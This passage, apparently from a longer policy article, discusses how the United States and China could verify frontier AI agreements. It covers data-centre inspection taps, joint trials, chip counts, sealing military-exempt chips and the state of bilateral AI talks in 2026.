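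Cankaya and colleagues want their taps to fit existing data centres. Builders could make that easier by bringing all the network cables through one room near the outer wall, leaving empty ducts for more fibre and giving each hall its own power meter. These changes are small at the design stage, whereas moving a data centre off a military base after it has opened would be extremely expensive.

The draft SL5 standard starts with chips, buildings and staff vetting because they take years to prepare. Tamper-evident chips would need a similar lead time, and governments that want inspectors to use the buildings can't safely wait for a treaty before deciding what to put in them. The mock SL5 data centres that Thiergart's team is building with frontier labs would offer a low-cost way to test whether an inspection room works.

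### Trials before a treaty

American and Chinese engineers could test most of these instruments without opening a real lab to each other. They could put a rack in a third country, run a model whose weights anyone can download, and let a team from each side try to cheat. Amodo cites the Joint Verification Experiment as a model for such tests. Its pilot uses H200 chips, which AsiaOne reported were the most advanced Nvidia chips China could buy under licence in November 2026. A joint trial could therefore use hardware both countries can legally obtain, although American engineers might need export licences to share technical details.

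The teams might not report every flaw they found. A government has a reason to disclose a flaw that would let its rival cheat, but it may prefer to keep quiet about one it could use itself. Independent attackers, like those in Lucid's trial, would make such flaws harder to keep secret.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by Chinese and Western researchers, also considers how the two countries could do verification research that both would trust. It distinguishes methods based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure, and says that they vary in maturity and still need testing.

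### Equal rules for unequal countries

Identical inspection rights could expose different things in the United States and China. If American labs have better methods, they have more to lose from instruments that might leak code. A Chinese lab that had obtained smuggled chips would have more to fear from inspectors recording serial numbers. Negotiators might have to trade one kind of access for another instead of agreeing on the same number of visits.

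The two countries may also use increasingly different hardware. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was ordering few H200s as it tried to develop its own chips. A guarantee processor made for Nvidia's products might not work with Huawei's. Meters, seals and network taps are easier to apply equally in both countries because they work with any chip.

Neither country could start with a reliable list of the other's chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which had matched only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to specific buildings. It had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them and attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. Hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, had no known owner at all.

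### The military exemption

Armed forces would probably insist on an exemption for some AI chips, and a government could then move its most advanced work to the exempt sites. A cap on the number of chips at those sites would limit the damage, but inspectors would struggle to tell whether a country was complying. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. A site with 5,000 chips might use only 5 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites of about this size could train a large model together. Ten such sites would have 50,000 chips, which could do in 180 days what 100,000 chips do in 90.

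One possible solution is for the host and inspectors to seal the exempt chips into groups with slow links at an unclassified warehouse, after which the host could take them anywhere. The inspectors would occasionally choose a few serial numbers at random. The host would wipe those machines and return them to the warehouse, where the inspectors would check the seals without learning where the machines had been. The host would need memory wiping to be sure that no secrets came back with the chips, and Amodo is already working on it.

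The armed forces could then run finished models in secret but would find it hard to pretrain a large one. The links would do less to prevent reinforcement learning, because chips spend much of that process generating answers, which doesn't require fast connections between groups of chips. A country could still hide undeclared chips, so the scheme would depend on an accurate count of the chips factories had sold.

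### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

Official talks are still far from this level of detail. In November 2024 the US and Chinese governments reached an agreement on AI in nuclear command and control. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a paper that Sandia published, suggested building on that agreement with a dialogue about military AI. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, China announced new talks on AI as an outcome of the summit. The US government initially issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

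In New York on 20 September, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials a system for reporting AI incidents, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. They did not discuss chip export controls. Days later both governments announced the incident channel and a dialogue. The White House said the dialogue's purpose was to "exchange views on risks and benefits", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Chinese account in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) is almost the same, and neither account mentions verification or inspectors.

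Trump then rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Bessent sounded more willing on 10 November. He expected the dialogue to cover how each country tests advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Those talks could eventually lead to joint work on verification, but comparing test methods doesn't require either side to prove which models it has.

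The Shenzhen pledge to keep humans involved in military decisions would be especially hard to check, because no instrument outside a command post can show whether an officer thought about a model's advice before approving it. By contrast, a meter can measure how much electricity a data centre uses.

Both governments had scheduled the next round of the dialogue for November, but by early December neither appeared to have announced that it took place. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). They still had tariff cuts to settle, and their trade truce was due to expire on 10 January.
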